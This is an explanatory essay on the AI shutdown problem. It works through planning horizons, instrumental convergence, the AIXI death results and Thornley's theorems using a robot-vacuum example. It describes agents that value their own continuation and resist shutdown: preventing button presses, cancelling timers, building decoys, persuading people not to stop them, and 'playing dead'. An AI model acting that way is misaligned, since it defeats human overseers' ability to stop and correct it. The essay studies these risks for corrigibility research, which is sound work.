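# Built-in commitments and external controls for stopping AI agents that value their own continuation

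## Persistent agents, planning horizons and kinds of stopping

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent that stops on command, does not try to prevent or bring about the command, and otherwise does its work competently. Much of the literature treats it as part of corrigibility, an agent's openness to correction by the people responsible for it. It has become a more practical concern as companies deploy AI systems that work on a delegated job for hours or days instead of answering one question at a time.

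Persistent agents keep memory and goals across many steps or sessions and act without a person prompting each step. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, trace persistence to ordinary engineering, such as stored memory, scheduled execution and multi-step workflows. An organisation's dependence on a process can also keep that process going, even when no single copy of the model runs throughout. They point out that none of this requires a desire for self-preservation. The difficulty begins when a persistent agent also plans ahead and its plans give some weight to its own running.

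### Agent, policy, reward and horizon

A rented household robot vacuum cleaner is an *agent*, a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, which affect what it observes next. Its *policy* is the rule that links situations to actions, such as "if the battery is below a fifth, return to the dock; otherwise clean the dirtiest room". Its *reward* is a number that the designer attaches to each step, such as one point for every day that ends with clean floors. The reward defines the goal, and the best policy collects the largest total over time. Skipping a charge to clean one more room can increase the robot's reward today but reduce it tomorrow.

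A total over time needs a rule for how much later points count. Designers usually supply a *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. A point due in k days counts for γ to the power k. With γ = 0.9, tomorrow's point counts for 0.9, the next day's for 0.81, and a point due in thirty days for about 0.04. One point a day for ever, starting today, then adds up to a finite sum:

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.9} = 10$$

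With γ = 0.99, the same stream is worth 100. The closer γ is to 1, the more the agent's current choice depends on rewards far in the future.

The *planning horizon* is the number of future steps that the agent counts when it compares options. A fixed horizon ends at a set date. If the rental contract runs out on 31 December and the robot counts nothing after that, it has 31 days to plan for on 1 December and two on 30 December. A rolling horizon moves forward with the agent. The robot plans the next thirty days, carries out the first day of the plan, and plans another thirty days the next morning, so the end of the window never gets closer. Engineers have long used controllers of this type to run industrial plants. The end doesn't get closer for an agent that discounts but has no end date, either. As long as it runs and the points keep coming, the future is still worth 10 on the thousandth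 morning, as it was on the first.

### Four events called stopping

Someone who remarks that the robot "has stopped" could mean any of four things.

| Event | In the case of the vacuum cleaner | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing a task | The last room is clean and no other job is waiting | A running robot with its memory intact |
| Pausing | The owner holds it for an hour while guests are in the house | A suspended process that resumes where it left off |
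| Shutting down with memory kept | The owner turns the power off; the map of the house stays in storage | No running process, but a saved state from which someone can restart it |
| Deletion | The rental company erases the software, the map and every backup | Nothing that could resume |

The boundary between the last two depends partly on what people do later. A shutdown with memory kept is temporary only if someone eventually restarts the robot, and the robot may have no way to check whether people will keep a promise to restart it.

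Stops also differ in who brings them about. A voluntary stop is one that the agent carries out by its own choice or disposition, as when the robot receives the message "stop", drives to its dock and powers down. An enforced stop takes effect whatever the agent chooses, as when the owner lifts the robot off the floor and removes the battery. If the robot stops on an order it could have ignored, the stop is voluntary, even if its makers trained it to obey every such order without weighing its options.

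### Continuation as an end and as a means

An agent values continuation as a means if it prefers to keep running only because running helps it reach some other goal. It values continuation as an end if it prefers to keep running even if running achieves nothing else. "Values" and "prefers" refer to how the agent ranks its options and don't imply that it has feelings.

Christopher Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, gives each case a formula. His Type A agent has continuation as its end. Its policy, π, is the one that maximises expected discounted time alive:

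$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_0]+\gamma\,\mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_1]+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_2]+\dots\big]$$

The subscripts number the steps, starting from 0. The symbol 𝟙[alive] equals 1 on every step on which the agent is alive and 0 on every other step, and 𝔼 is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The Type B agent maximises expected discounted reward, where r is the reward at each step:

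$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0+\gamma\,r_1+\gamma^2\,r_2+\dots\big]$$

The second formula has no term for survival. Survival matters to a Type B agent only because a robot that stops running collects no more reward.

That is enough to make the two agents behave alike much of the time. Suppose the vacuum cleaner earns exactly one point on every day it runs and none otherwise. Then r equals 𝟙[alive] on every step, so the two sums are equal and the same policies are best for both agents. If the owner plans to switch the robot off for good tonight, the sum drops from 10 to 1 for either agent (with γ = 0.9), and both have the same reason to avoid it. An observer who sees the robot hide under the sofa can tell that it prefers running to stopping, but can't tell whether it values the points or running itself.

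The two agents behave differently when work and survival conflict. Suppose the owner offers a one-off job on the staircase, worth 8 points today instead of the usual 1, with an even chance of a fall that destroys the robot. A Type B robot compares 10 points for staying on the flat with 8 + ½ × 9 = 12.5 for the stairs, and takes the stairs. A Type A robot counts only days alive, so it compares 10 days on the flat with an expected 1 + ½ × 9 = 5.5 on the stairs, and refuses. Altman argues that in most environments the two types can leave indistinguishable records of behaviour, so outside monitoring cannot reliably tell them apart; his own detection method has so far separated them only in a small simulated grid. The staircase example suggests that a well-chosen test could still be informative, at least with agents this simple, but ordinary operation may never present such a choice.

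The two robots also differ after the task is finished, and this difference matters more for stopping. Once the Type B robot has done everything that earns reward, each later r is zero. Its future is then worth nothing whether it runs or not, so it loses nothing by being stopped. The Type A robot's future is still worth 10, because the task was never its reason to run.

The first formula also doesn't specify what counts as alive. If only days of actual running count, a week's pause starting now cuts the Type A robot's total from 10 to about 4.8 with γ = 0.9, and from 100 to about 93 with γ = 0.99. The robot then has some reason to avoid even a pause that is certain to end, and more reason the more steeply it discounts. If every day on which a restartable copy exists counts, only deletion lowers the total, while a pause or a shutdown with the memory kept leaves it unchanged. Two agents that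 both "value continuation" can therefore rank the events in the table differently.

### Why almost any goal makes survival useful

The argument that agents will value continuation at least as a means predates the systems to which people now apply it. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a talk the same year, published as Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, he stressed that the argument applies to any system that picks the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether engineers build it from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

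Omohundro often uses the example of a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot's goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so futures in which someone unplugs it score very low. A system that maximises its expected score will therefore adopt the subgoal of preventing them. Nobody has to program a survival instinct, because the subgoal follows from the original goal and a correct forecast.

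The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His "instrumental convergence thesis" states that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is his first example. If a goal extends some way into the future, an agent that still exists then can usually do something to further it. Bostrom objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug like those people feel, whereas people find it useful to file tax returns without having a drive to do so.

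The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up the point by saying of a robot sent for coffee that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He wrote in Scientific American that a machine's wish to preserve its own existence follows logically from having a purpose, and is neither innate nor put in by humans. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), including Russell, argue against the common reassurance that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to protect itself. They argue that even a robot wholly indifferent between life and death must avoid death if death would prevent it from reaching its goal.

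This argument shows that most goals that reach into the future give an agent a reason to keep running, but it does not show how strong that reason is. Bostrom claims only that agents would care about survival "to some degree" and under "a fairly wide range of conditions". Omohundro goes further and concludes that the chess robot would kill a roboticist who kept trying to unplug it. His conclusion depends on the robot having no goal except chess and being able to carry out the plan. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that the formal theorems on power-seeking describe optimal policies in particular mathematical models and do not show that learned systems will follow such policies.

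Software also complicates the argument because a program can exist in many copies. Bostrom infers that the survival of one particular copy may matter little to such an agent, provided that something with the same goals carries on. Omohundro agrees that copies make any single loss less serious, but expects each copy to protect itself anyway, since it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Both describe agents that value continuation as a means. The Type B vacuum cleaner, for example, has no reason to resist a replacement that is certain to clean the same floors equally well. A Type A robot whose score counts its own days alive would still lose by being replaced, because the replacement's days would not add to that score.

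### How continuation could become an end

Bostrom observes that humans seem to place some final value on survival, but that artificial agents need not. An artificial agent might still come to do so in at least three ways.

A designer could build in the value an agent places on its own continuation. This is less sinister than it sounds. In a standard machine learning exercise, a program balances a pole on a moving cart, often earning one point on every step until the pole falls. That reward has the same form as Altman's first formula, with "upright" in place of "alive". Some writers also see a place for deliberate self-protection in machines. In *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, Fisher argues that self-preservation in AI need not endanger humans if it is properly engineered.

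Training could produce it unintentionally. Training favours whatever policy scores well, and in the example where the robot earns one point for each day it runs, a policy aimed at clean floors and a policy aimed at staying on earn identical scores. Training therefore has no basis for favouring one over the other, just as an observer cannot tell them apart. Altman connects this possibility with the theory of mesa-optimisation, according to which a trained model may become an optimiser whose objective differs from the one its training rewarded. He cites the theory as a possible threat and does not assume that it describes existing systems.

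The third way is for a reward to treat a means as an end. People often choose things for what they expect to gain from them later. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how a reward function learned from such choices can assign value to the thing itself rather than to what it leads to. For example, if an owner always prefers a robot to be switched on because it will clean tomorrow, the robot might learn that being switched on is good in itself.

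Designers have two kinds of remedy for an agent that would rather keep running. The first is a built-in commitment to stop, a feature set in advance that makes the agent stop voluntarily under a stated condition, even if by then it rates continuing as better. ("Commitment to stop" is a plain description; technical papers mostly use the terms "corrigibility" or "the shutdown problem".) The second is an external control, such as a power switch that a robot cannot reach, which enforces a stop whether or not the agent cooperates and so has to withstand anything the agent can do to prevent it.

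## Why planning ahead gives the agent no reason to stop

At every step, an agent that values running can either run for one more step or stop for good. Let c be the value it puts on a step of running, and k the total penalty in its reward for that step, such as for electricity use or wear. One more step is then worth x = c − k, and stopping is worth 0 from then on.

Giving the stopped state a value of zero is a standard convention. The artint.info textbook chapter *Decision Processes* defines a stopping state as one that no action can change and that yields no further reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) models shutdown the same way, with an action OFF that takes the agent from any state to a null state worth 0 forever.

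### Working back from the last step

A planner can find its best course by backward induction. It works out the best choice at the last step, then the best choice at the step before, and so on back to the present. Write V(n) for the value of the best plan when n steps remain:

$$V(n)=\max\big(0,\ x+V(n-1)\big),\qquad V(0)=0$$

The 0 inside the brackets is the value of stopping now. The other term is the value of running for one more step and then doing whatever is best. With one step left, the agent compares 0 with x. If x is positive, it runs. With two steps left, it predicts that it will run at the last one, so it compares 0 with 2x, and with n steps left it compares 0 with nx. Since nx is also positive, the agent continues at every step. If x is negative, V(n) is 0 for every n and the agent stops at once. If x is 0, the two options tie and the recursion doesn't determine which one the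 agent chooses.

This is a simple case of the general equation for valuing a state, which appears in course notes from the United States Naval Academy (USNA). In the general version, the agent can have any number of actions, each action can lead to several states with different probabilities, and a discount factor γ multiplies the value of the next state. Discounting reduces the value of later steps but can't make it negative, because the agent can always stop and take 0. Altman's Type A agent, which maximises its discounted time alive, is the case with c = 1 and k = 0.

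So when x is positive, looking further ahead only gives the agent more reason to keep running. With a longer plan, it loses more by stopping now, and no step in the plan makes stopping the better choice.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any published study. The rented robot vacuum cleaner has three rooms to clean, one per step, and earns 10 points when it finishes the third. It loses 0.4 points for each step. It has a fixed horizon of eight steps and doesn't discount future rewards.

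Suppose first that c = 0, so the robot values running only as a means. Before step 1, it expects to earn 10 points and lose 0.4 for each of three steps, a net gain of 10 − 1.2 = 8.8, so it starts cleaning. Once the third room is clean, another step would lose 0.4 points and gain nothing, so the robot stops after step 3 with five steps unused.

Now suppose c = 1. Each step of running is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 even when there is nothing to clean. After step 3 the robot has five steps left, so continuing is worth 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 more than stopping. The table compares this advantage at each later step with that of a robot on a rolling five-step horizon.

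| Choice before step | c = 0, fixed horizon | c = 1, fixed horizon | c = 1, rolling horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.4, so it stops | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | Already stopped | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 6 | Already stopped | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 7 | Already stopped | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 8 | Already stopped | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 9 | Already stopped | No steps left to compare | 3.0 |

The 10 points play no part in the comparison after step 3, because the robot has them whether it runs on or not.

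The advantage in each row is also what the robot would lose if somebody stopped it at that point. A robot with 3.0 to lose may still do nothing to prevent the stop. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a capable system will not necessarily resist intervention just because running is useful to it, and that the conditions under which it would resist are a separate question.

### Reaching the end of a plan without choosing to stop

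In the fixed-horizon column, the advantage of running shrinks towards zero, but the robot never comes to prefer stopping. At step 8 it still prefers running by 0.6, and after step 8 it has no more steps to compare. Then either something else ends the run, such as the owner or a timer, or the program carries on with a planner that assigns every option a value of 0.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent of this kind, which has a set lifetime and is presumably retired afterward. People would retire the agent, and the recursion contains no step in which the agent decides to retire.

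Suppose the owner extends the horizon after step 8 by resetting the end date to step 12. The robot now has four steps ahead of it, and it continues because doing so is worth 2.4. She can repeat this as often as she likes with the same result. Before the reset, though, the robot had no reason to ask for the extra steps, because its total counted nothing after step 8.

A second robot could behave identically up to step 8 for a different reason. Its total counts every future step, but it knows that the owner will unplug it after step 8. An extension to step 12 would be worth 2.4 to this robot even before the owner offers one. The first robot's goal includes the end date, but the second robot may try to change that date because its goal treats it only as a fact about the world.

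Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, show how training can produce either kind of agent. In one experiment, they trained a simulated one-legged robot to move forward and told it how much time remained. It learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the end. This gains distance within the 300-step limit, but the robot would fall over if the simulation continued. In another experiment, they trained the robot in episodes of only 200 steps, but when time ran out, the learning algorithm added an estimate of the rewards still to come instead of the usual zero. The trained robot could hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

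The difference lies in V(0), the value the recursion uses at the time limit. An agent that learns V(0) = 0 has a fixed horizon. If the training procedure replaces that zero with the value of running further, the agent learns to keep going, however short its training episodes were. A developer therefore can't infer from a time limit in training that the trained system plans only that far ahead.

Fixed horizons are also hard to set in practice. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that an agent's lifetime is usually not known in advance, because people are often willing to run an agent longer if its outputs are good.

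### Why a rolling horizon never runs down

For the robot on a rolling horizon, continuing to run is still worth 3.0 at step 9,000. For one that discounts with γ = 0.9 and has no end date, it is worth 6.0 at every step. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that such an agent only appears to have no horizon. Most of its total comes from rewards in the near future, so the discount factor gives it an "effective horizon", here about ten steps long, that moves forward with the agent.

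A rolling horizon can even keep an agent from carrying out its own plan to stop. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that can collect a single payoff or wait for a larger one. The payoff is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At each step, the agent considers only that step and the next. At the first step it waits, planning to collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step it sees that it could collect 3/4 at the third, so it waits again. It does this forever and receives nothing. If the payoff were a reward for shutting down, the agent would always plan to shut down at the next step and never do so.

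Lattimore and Hutter call this behaviour time-inconsistent because the agent abandons its earlier plan without having learned anything new. An agent with a fixed horizon avoids the problem because it waits until its final step and collects. A constant discount factor also avoids it. With γ = 0.9, the payoff as judged from the first step is worth 0.60 at the second step, about 0.61 at the third and 0.58 at the fourth, so the agent plans to collect at the third step and does so. Lattimore and Hutter prove that plans stay consistent in every environment only if the weights an agent later gives to future steps are proportional to the weights it gave them at the start. If the weight depends only on the delay, only a constant discount factor meets this condition.

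Without a discount on future rewards or an end date, there may be no best time to stop. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives the example of a one-off reward of 1 − 1/t for acting at step t. The agent should act at some point, but acting one step later always earns a larger reward.

A short rolling planning window, which a designer might use to keep an agent modest, stays short only if the agent doesn't model its own later planning. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) describes this problem for investment decisions. An agent that takes account of what it will do tomorrow has to consider everything up to tomorrow's horizon, which is one day beyond today's. Tomorrow's decision depends in turn on the horizon of the day after, and repeating this step extends the horizon into the distant future.

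### Where the result fails

The result depends on three assumptions, each of which can fail: x is positive, stopping is worth 0, and the stop takes effect within the steps the agent counts.

If running costs more than c, the value the agent places on it, x is negative and the agent stops as soon as no payoff lies ahead. The University of Waterloo's *CS 486/686 Lecture 14 Markov Decision Process* illustrates this with a small grid that has two exits, one worth +1 and the other −1. If the agent loses 0.04 per step, it takes a long detour to the good exit to avoid slipping into the bad one. If it loses more than 1.6284 per step, it heads for the nearest exit, even the one worth −1. If it gains anything per step, it avoids both exits. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, shows the same effect in an environment with three states. With a reward of +1 per step, the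 best policy is to move back and forth between two states until time runs out, but with −1 per step, it is to move to the third state, which ends the episode.

The sign of x can also be an accident of design. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) examined systems that learn by imitating an expert. A second network, the discriminator, scores how closely each move resembles the expert's, and this score is converted into the reward. One common formula for the reward can never be negative, so it rewards the learner for every step before the end, whatever the task. In their example, the expert reaches the goal in two moves. A learner can instead make the first move, go back, repeat the first move and then finish. With γ = 0.99, this loop yields more total reward whenever the reward for the first move exceeds about 2% of the reward for the last one. The formula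 gives 0.3 for the first move and 0.477 for the last, so the first reward is 63% of the last. Another common formula can never be positive, and it pushes learners to end the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues propose learning a value for the stopped state from the expert's demonstrations instead of assuming that stopping is worth 0.

If an agent values running as a means, whether x is positive or negative depends on all of its goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises this objection to the usual argument from instrumental convergence. Self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. A robot that wants clean floors and also wants its owner to sleep has a reason to run at night and a reason not to, and the existence of the first reason doesn't show that it is the stronger one.

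**A declining value of running.** Suppose that after the third room the value of a step falls from 1 to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and then 0. After subtracting the cost of 0.4, the five steps are worth 0.6, 0.35, 0.1, −0.15 and −0.4, so the robot stops by itself after step 6. The value has to fall below the cost for this to happen, so the robot would never stop if the value levelled off at 0.5. Later steps matter too, because a planner will take a step worth −0.4 to reach one worth 0.6.

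Satiation is an abrupt version of the same thing. A robot that wants to run for only six steps in total gains nothing from a seventh. But it stops only if it is fairly sure it has already run for six. If it thinks there is a probability p that the next step still counts towards the six, that step is worth p − 0.4, and it continues whenever p is above 0.4.

**A reward for stopping.** The agent stops if stopping now brings a reward that it can't collect later and that exceeds the value of continuing to run (3.0 at step 4 of the example). Rewarding stops creates other problems, one of which is directly relevant to the sign of x. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent whose human overseer wants it to shut down. A reward function learned from the overseer's choices may assign some reward to steps that lead towards shutdown, which could give the agent an incentive to keep running and collect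 that reward indefinitely.

**A stop that takes effect beyond the horizon.** An agent has no reason to avoid losing steps it doesn't count. Pardo and colleagues give an example they call the "Last Moment" problem. An agent can stay put for no reward or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 for the jump and −1 at every step afterwards. The best policy for an agent with a fixed horizon is to wait and jump at the final step, because the penalties all fall after its horizon. Such an agent would also accept a permanent shutdown after its last step in return for any gain before it.

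On a rolling horizon, the same indifference is temporary. Suppose that at step 4 the owner sets a timer that will shut the robot down just before step 12. The robot's five-step window covers steps 4 to 8, so the timer doesn't reduce the reward it expects in that window, and it has no reason to object. At step 8 the window reaches step 12, and the timer reduces the expected reward by 0.6 points. By step 11 the reduction is 2.4 points. The robot would have agreed to the timer at step 4 for a trivial reward, but by step 11 it would give up more than 2 points to remove it. Whether the shutdown still happens then depends on whether the robot can cancel the timer.

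Short-sightedness can remove a robot's reason to keep running as a means to a reward, but not its reason to keep running for its own sake. A robot with c = 0 that looks only one step ahead sees the 0.4 points it would lose before the first room and stops at once. It would have to look three steps ahead to see the 10 points. Steep discounting has the same effect. With γ = 0.2, the whole job is worth −0.4 − 0.08 + 0.384, or about −0.1, from the start. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) mentions a high discount rate as one way an objective can encourage shutdown. But this makes the robot useless for any job longer than its foresight, and it doesn't stop a robot with c = 1, for which the very next step is worth 0.6.

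Even where one of these conditions makes an agent stop, a small change in its circumstances might undo the effect. Gunter and colleagues studied this for agents whose policies are optimal or nearly so, representing shutdown as a set of states that the agent cannot leave. Suppose that in one environment every policy within a margin ε of the best shuts down, on average, in fewer than N steps. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment every policy within ε/2 of the best shuts down in fewer than N + 1, unless the agent "plays dead" by moving to a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, and then the guarantee fails. The result also excludes cases in which stopping is only slightly better than continuing, such as x = −0.001, because it requires every near-best policy in the original environment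 to shut down.

### Death as missing probability

The most general version of the result concerns AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. No real computer can run AIXI exactly. It predicts what it will observe next by combining the predictions of all possible programs, and some of those programs stop producing output. Its probabilities for the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing part as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die:

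$$L = 1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

Here h is the history so far, a is the action under consideration, e is a possible next observation together with its reward, and ν is the agent's model of the environment. If the model gives probability 0.7 to observing a clean floor, 0.2 to observing a dirty one, and 0 to every other observation, the remaining 0.1 is the probability of death. Death here means that the agent makes no more observations and takes no more actions.

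Martin and colleagues prove that a value-maximising agent behaves exactly as if death were a state it can never leave, with a reward of 0 at every step. Nobody has to program that zero into the agent, because rewards it never receives add nothing to its total.

Two theorems cover an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are bounded and never negative, and at least one action has positive value, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If rewards are bounded and always negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available. Both results follow because certain death has a value of 0, which is less than any positive total and more than any negative one.

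This is the same dependence on the sign of x that the recursion showed, but in a far more general setting. Adding the same constant to every reward normally makes no difference to what an agent of this type prefers. But if a designer shifts the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, death changes from the worst possible outcome to the best, because its value stays at 0 while everything else moves. In the vacuum cleaner example, subtracting 1 from the reward for each step of running turns 0.6 into −0.4. With the original rewards, the robot would never have stopped after the third room, but now it stops as soon as that room is clean. It still cleans the rooms first, because the 10 points outweigh the negative rewards for the steps needed to earn them.

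The theorems concern certain death, but giving death a value of zero also affects choices under risk. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, one action gives a reward of 1. The other gives a reward of 2 half the time and otherwise ends the run with no reward. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent gives up the chance of a double reward to keep running.

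Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safeguard by giving an agent an incentive to destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk. Gunter and colleagues add that an agent that seeks to shut down immediately is fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of doing its work.

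AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is. Martin and colleagues show that its estimate of the risk of death on the path it follows shrinks towards zero, even if the true risk does not. The agent can never observe its own death, so each risk it survives counts as evidence that the environment is safe. It may still predict that a different action, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. Such an agent could therefore give stopping its correct value of 0 and still underestimate how likely a stop is.

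Martin and colleagues say it would be naive to expect all agents to conform to their theoretical sketch, and that agents people can actually build may behave differently. Their interpretation of the missing probability is also open to dispute, and one of its originators is among those who question it. Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a chance of death. They propose treating it as ignorance: the agent's model has failed to predict what comes next, rather than predicted that nothing will. Under one rule they examine, the agent fills the gap by assuming the worst rewards that could follow. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this gives the same values as the death interpretation, and the agent still avoids the gap. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst continuation is −1 at every later step, so the agent no longer has a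 reason to seek the gap out. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that such pessimism is justified, but their alternative shows that the death-seeking result depends on giving a stop the value 0. That assumption is natural when the agent really does stop, but much less so when its model has only failed to predict what comes next.

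## When an agent with no reason to stop will resist being stopped

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a robot that prefers to keep running can resist a stop only if it also has actions that can affect the interruption and a policy that uses them. A robot vacuum cleaner that cannot tell what its owner intends and cannot reach its own power switch will stop when she presses it, however much it values running.

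In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thornley (2024) observes that DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero doesn't know people could shut it down and couldn't prevent it even if it did, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. Other agents may know about their off switch and be able to disable it, copy themselves to another server, or make promises and threats. Whether one of these agents stops depends partly on what it wants. Thornley proves three theorems about when such an agent will interfere with its own shutdown.

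### Preventing, leaving or pressing the button

Thornley imagines an agent with a shutdown button that people can press. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose the vacuum cleaner faces this choice after cleaning the third room, when continuing to run is worth 3.0 to it and stopping is worth 0. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Action | Chance of a press | Value to the robot |
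|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.7 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.3 |

The robot tries to prevent the button press. It would do the same if continuing to run were worth only 0.01, because preventing the press carries no penalty in this set-up. If continuing to run had a negative value, the robot would try to get its button pressed.

Thornley's first theorem extends this to agents whose preferences may not come with numbers attached. It covers any agent that meets six conditions:

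- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer. (A prospect is a set of possible futures with a probability for each.)
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges each action by what it predicts will follow.
- It doesn't mind tampering with the button, or leaving it alone, for its own sake.
- Moving probability between outcomes that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
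- Its preferences are transitive: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it also prefers a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.

In outline, the proof starts from the fact that the three actions change only the chance of a press. What happens after a press differs only in which action the agent took before it, and by the third and fourth conditions the agent doesn't care about that. Each action is therefore a gamble between the same two prospects, stopping and running on, at different odds. By the last condition, an agent that prefers to run on picks the action with the lowest chance of a press.

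Thornley's second theorem shows why it is difficult to avoid this problem by building an agent with no preference about the button. The theorem adds a condition called completeness, which means that given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. Thornley's example is an agent that can have a short run or a long one and discover between zero and five facts in either. For a given length of run, it always prefers more facts. Suppose it ranks a short run with three facts equal to a long run with three. Since it prefers a long run with four facts to a long run with three, it must also prefer the long run with four to the short run with three. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent must have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run.

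Thornley acknowledges that an agent can be useful without having exactly this pattern of preferences. But a useful agent must distinguish better work from worse, and the more finely it does so, the more often it will care whether someone presses the button.

### Patience and the price of prevention

The first theorem assumes that the agent can tamper with the button without giving anything up. In practice, tampering takes time and energy that the agent could use for its work, so an agent with only a slight preference for running might not bother. Thornley's third theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to tamper with the button, which depends on its patience, meaning its willingness to accept less now for more later.

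Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and places no value on a step without discoveries if shutdown follows. Then it would rather find nothing at the first step, prevent a shutdown at the second and find 101 facts there than find 50 facts and shut down. It is willing to use all the resources that would have gone into finding those 50 facts to prevent shutdown instead. With a discount factor γ, it would give up at most 101 × γ facts at the first step to prevent shutdown, or about 91 if γ is 0.9 and 20 if γ is 0.2.

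The planning horizon similarly affects how many points the vacuum cleaner would give up to prevent a press. In the table above, prevention lowers the chance of a press by 0.4, so before step 4 the vacuum cleaner would give up at most 0.4 × 3.0 = 1.2 points. With a fixed horizon, this limit falls to 0.96 before step 5 and to 0.24 before step 8. With a rolling horizon, it stays at 1.2. If prevention took away 1 point, a vacuum cleaner with a fixed horizon would stop choosing it after one step, while one with a rolling horizon would keep choosing it.

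Thornley calls making agents impatient a promising approach, but expects less patient agents to be less useful to people. The people in charge would also have to make sure that tampering always required a greater sacrifice than the agent would accept.

Developers could also try to break the third condition by training an agent to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts that they could be confident in the result. An agent rewarded for not blocking a person's way to the button might learn only not to do that. It could still talk the person out of pressing the button, build a decoy or get another agent to do the blocking. An aversion that was strong enough in training might also be outweighed when the agent finds a larger opportunity than any it met there. Thornley connects this with the third theorem, that a patient agent will make some sacrifices to keep running, and acting against an aversion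 may be one of them.

### What a request to stop changes

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the first theorem but disputes what follows from it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, he argues that the theorem describes an agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers eating something it has picked up on a walk to not eating it, but prefers dropping it once he has asked it to.

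He extends Thornley's set-up with an earlier step in which a person may request a shutdown. A request changes the agent's beliefs, because it is evidence that carrying on would do harm. An agent that cares about the harm may then prefer stopping to running, in which case the first theorem implies that it will help bring about the shutdown. A request can also change which course of events the agent prefers. An agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent between complying with a request and defying it, even if everything afterwards is the same, so it no longer meets the third condition.

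In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a robot whose total utility is the sum of one term for its task and another for the shutdown instruction, with neither term depending on the other. They show that such a robot can't be both useful and reliably open to shutdown. To be both, a robot has to rank stopping higher when the person has said "shut down" and running higher when she has said "don't". They add that this dependence on the instruction is simple to state but hard for a system to learn from data about people's preferences.

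Thorstad's point that survival may not serve an agent's goals as a whole applies even before any request. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, a robot might find it useful to keep running and still not deceive its owner to do so. Thornley's first theorem excludes this possibility because it assumes that the three actions differ only in how likely the button is to be pressed.

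These objections show that resistance doesn't follow from the usefulness of survival alone, but not that an agent will comply. That depends on how much it cares about harm and about people's wishes. Thorstad's question is also fairly narrow. He asks whether people could shut down an agent about to cause an existential catastrophe, when an urgent request would be strong evidence of harm. An owner who turns off the vacuum cleaner because she is tired of the noise gives it much weaker evidence. If it complies, it is more likely doing so because it cares about her wishes than because she has changed its mind about the consequences.

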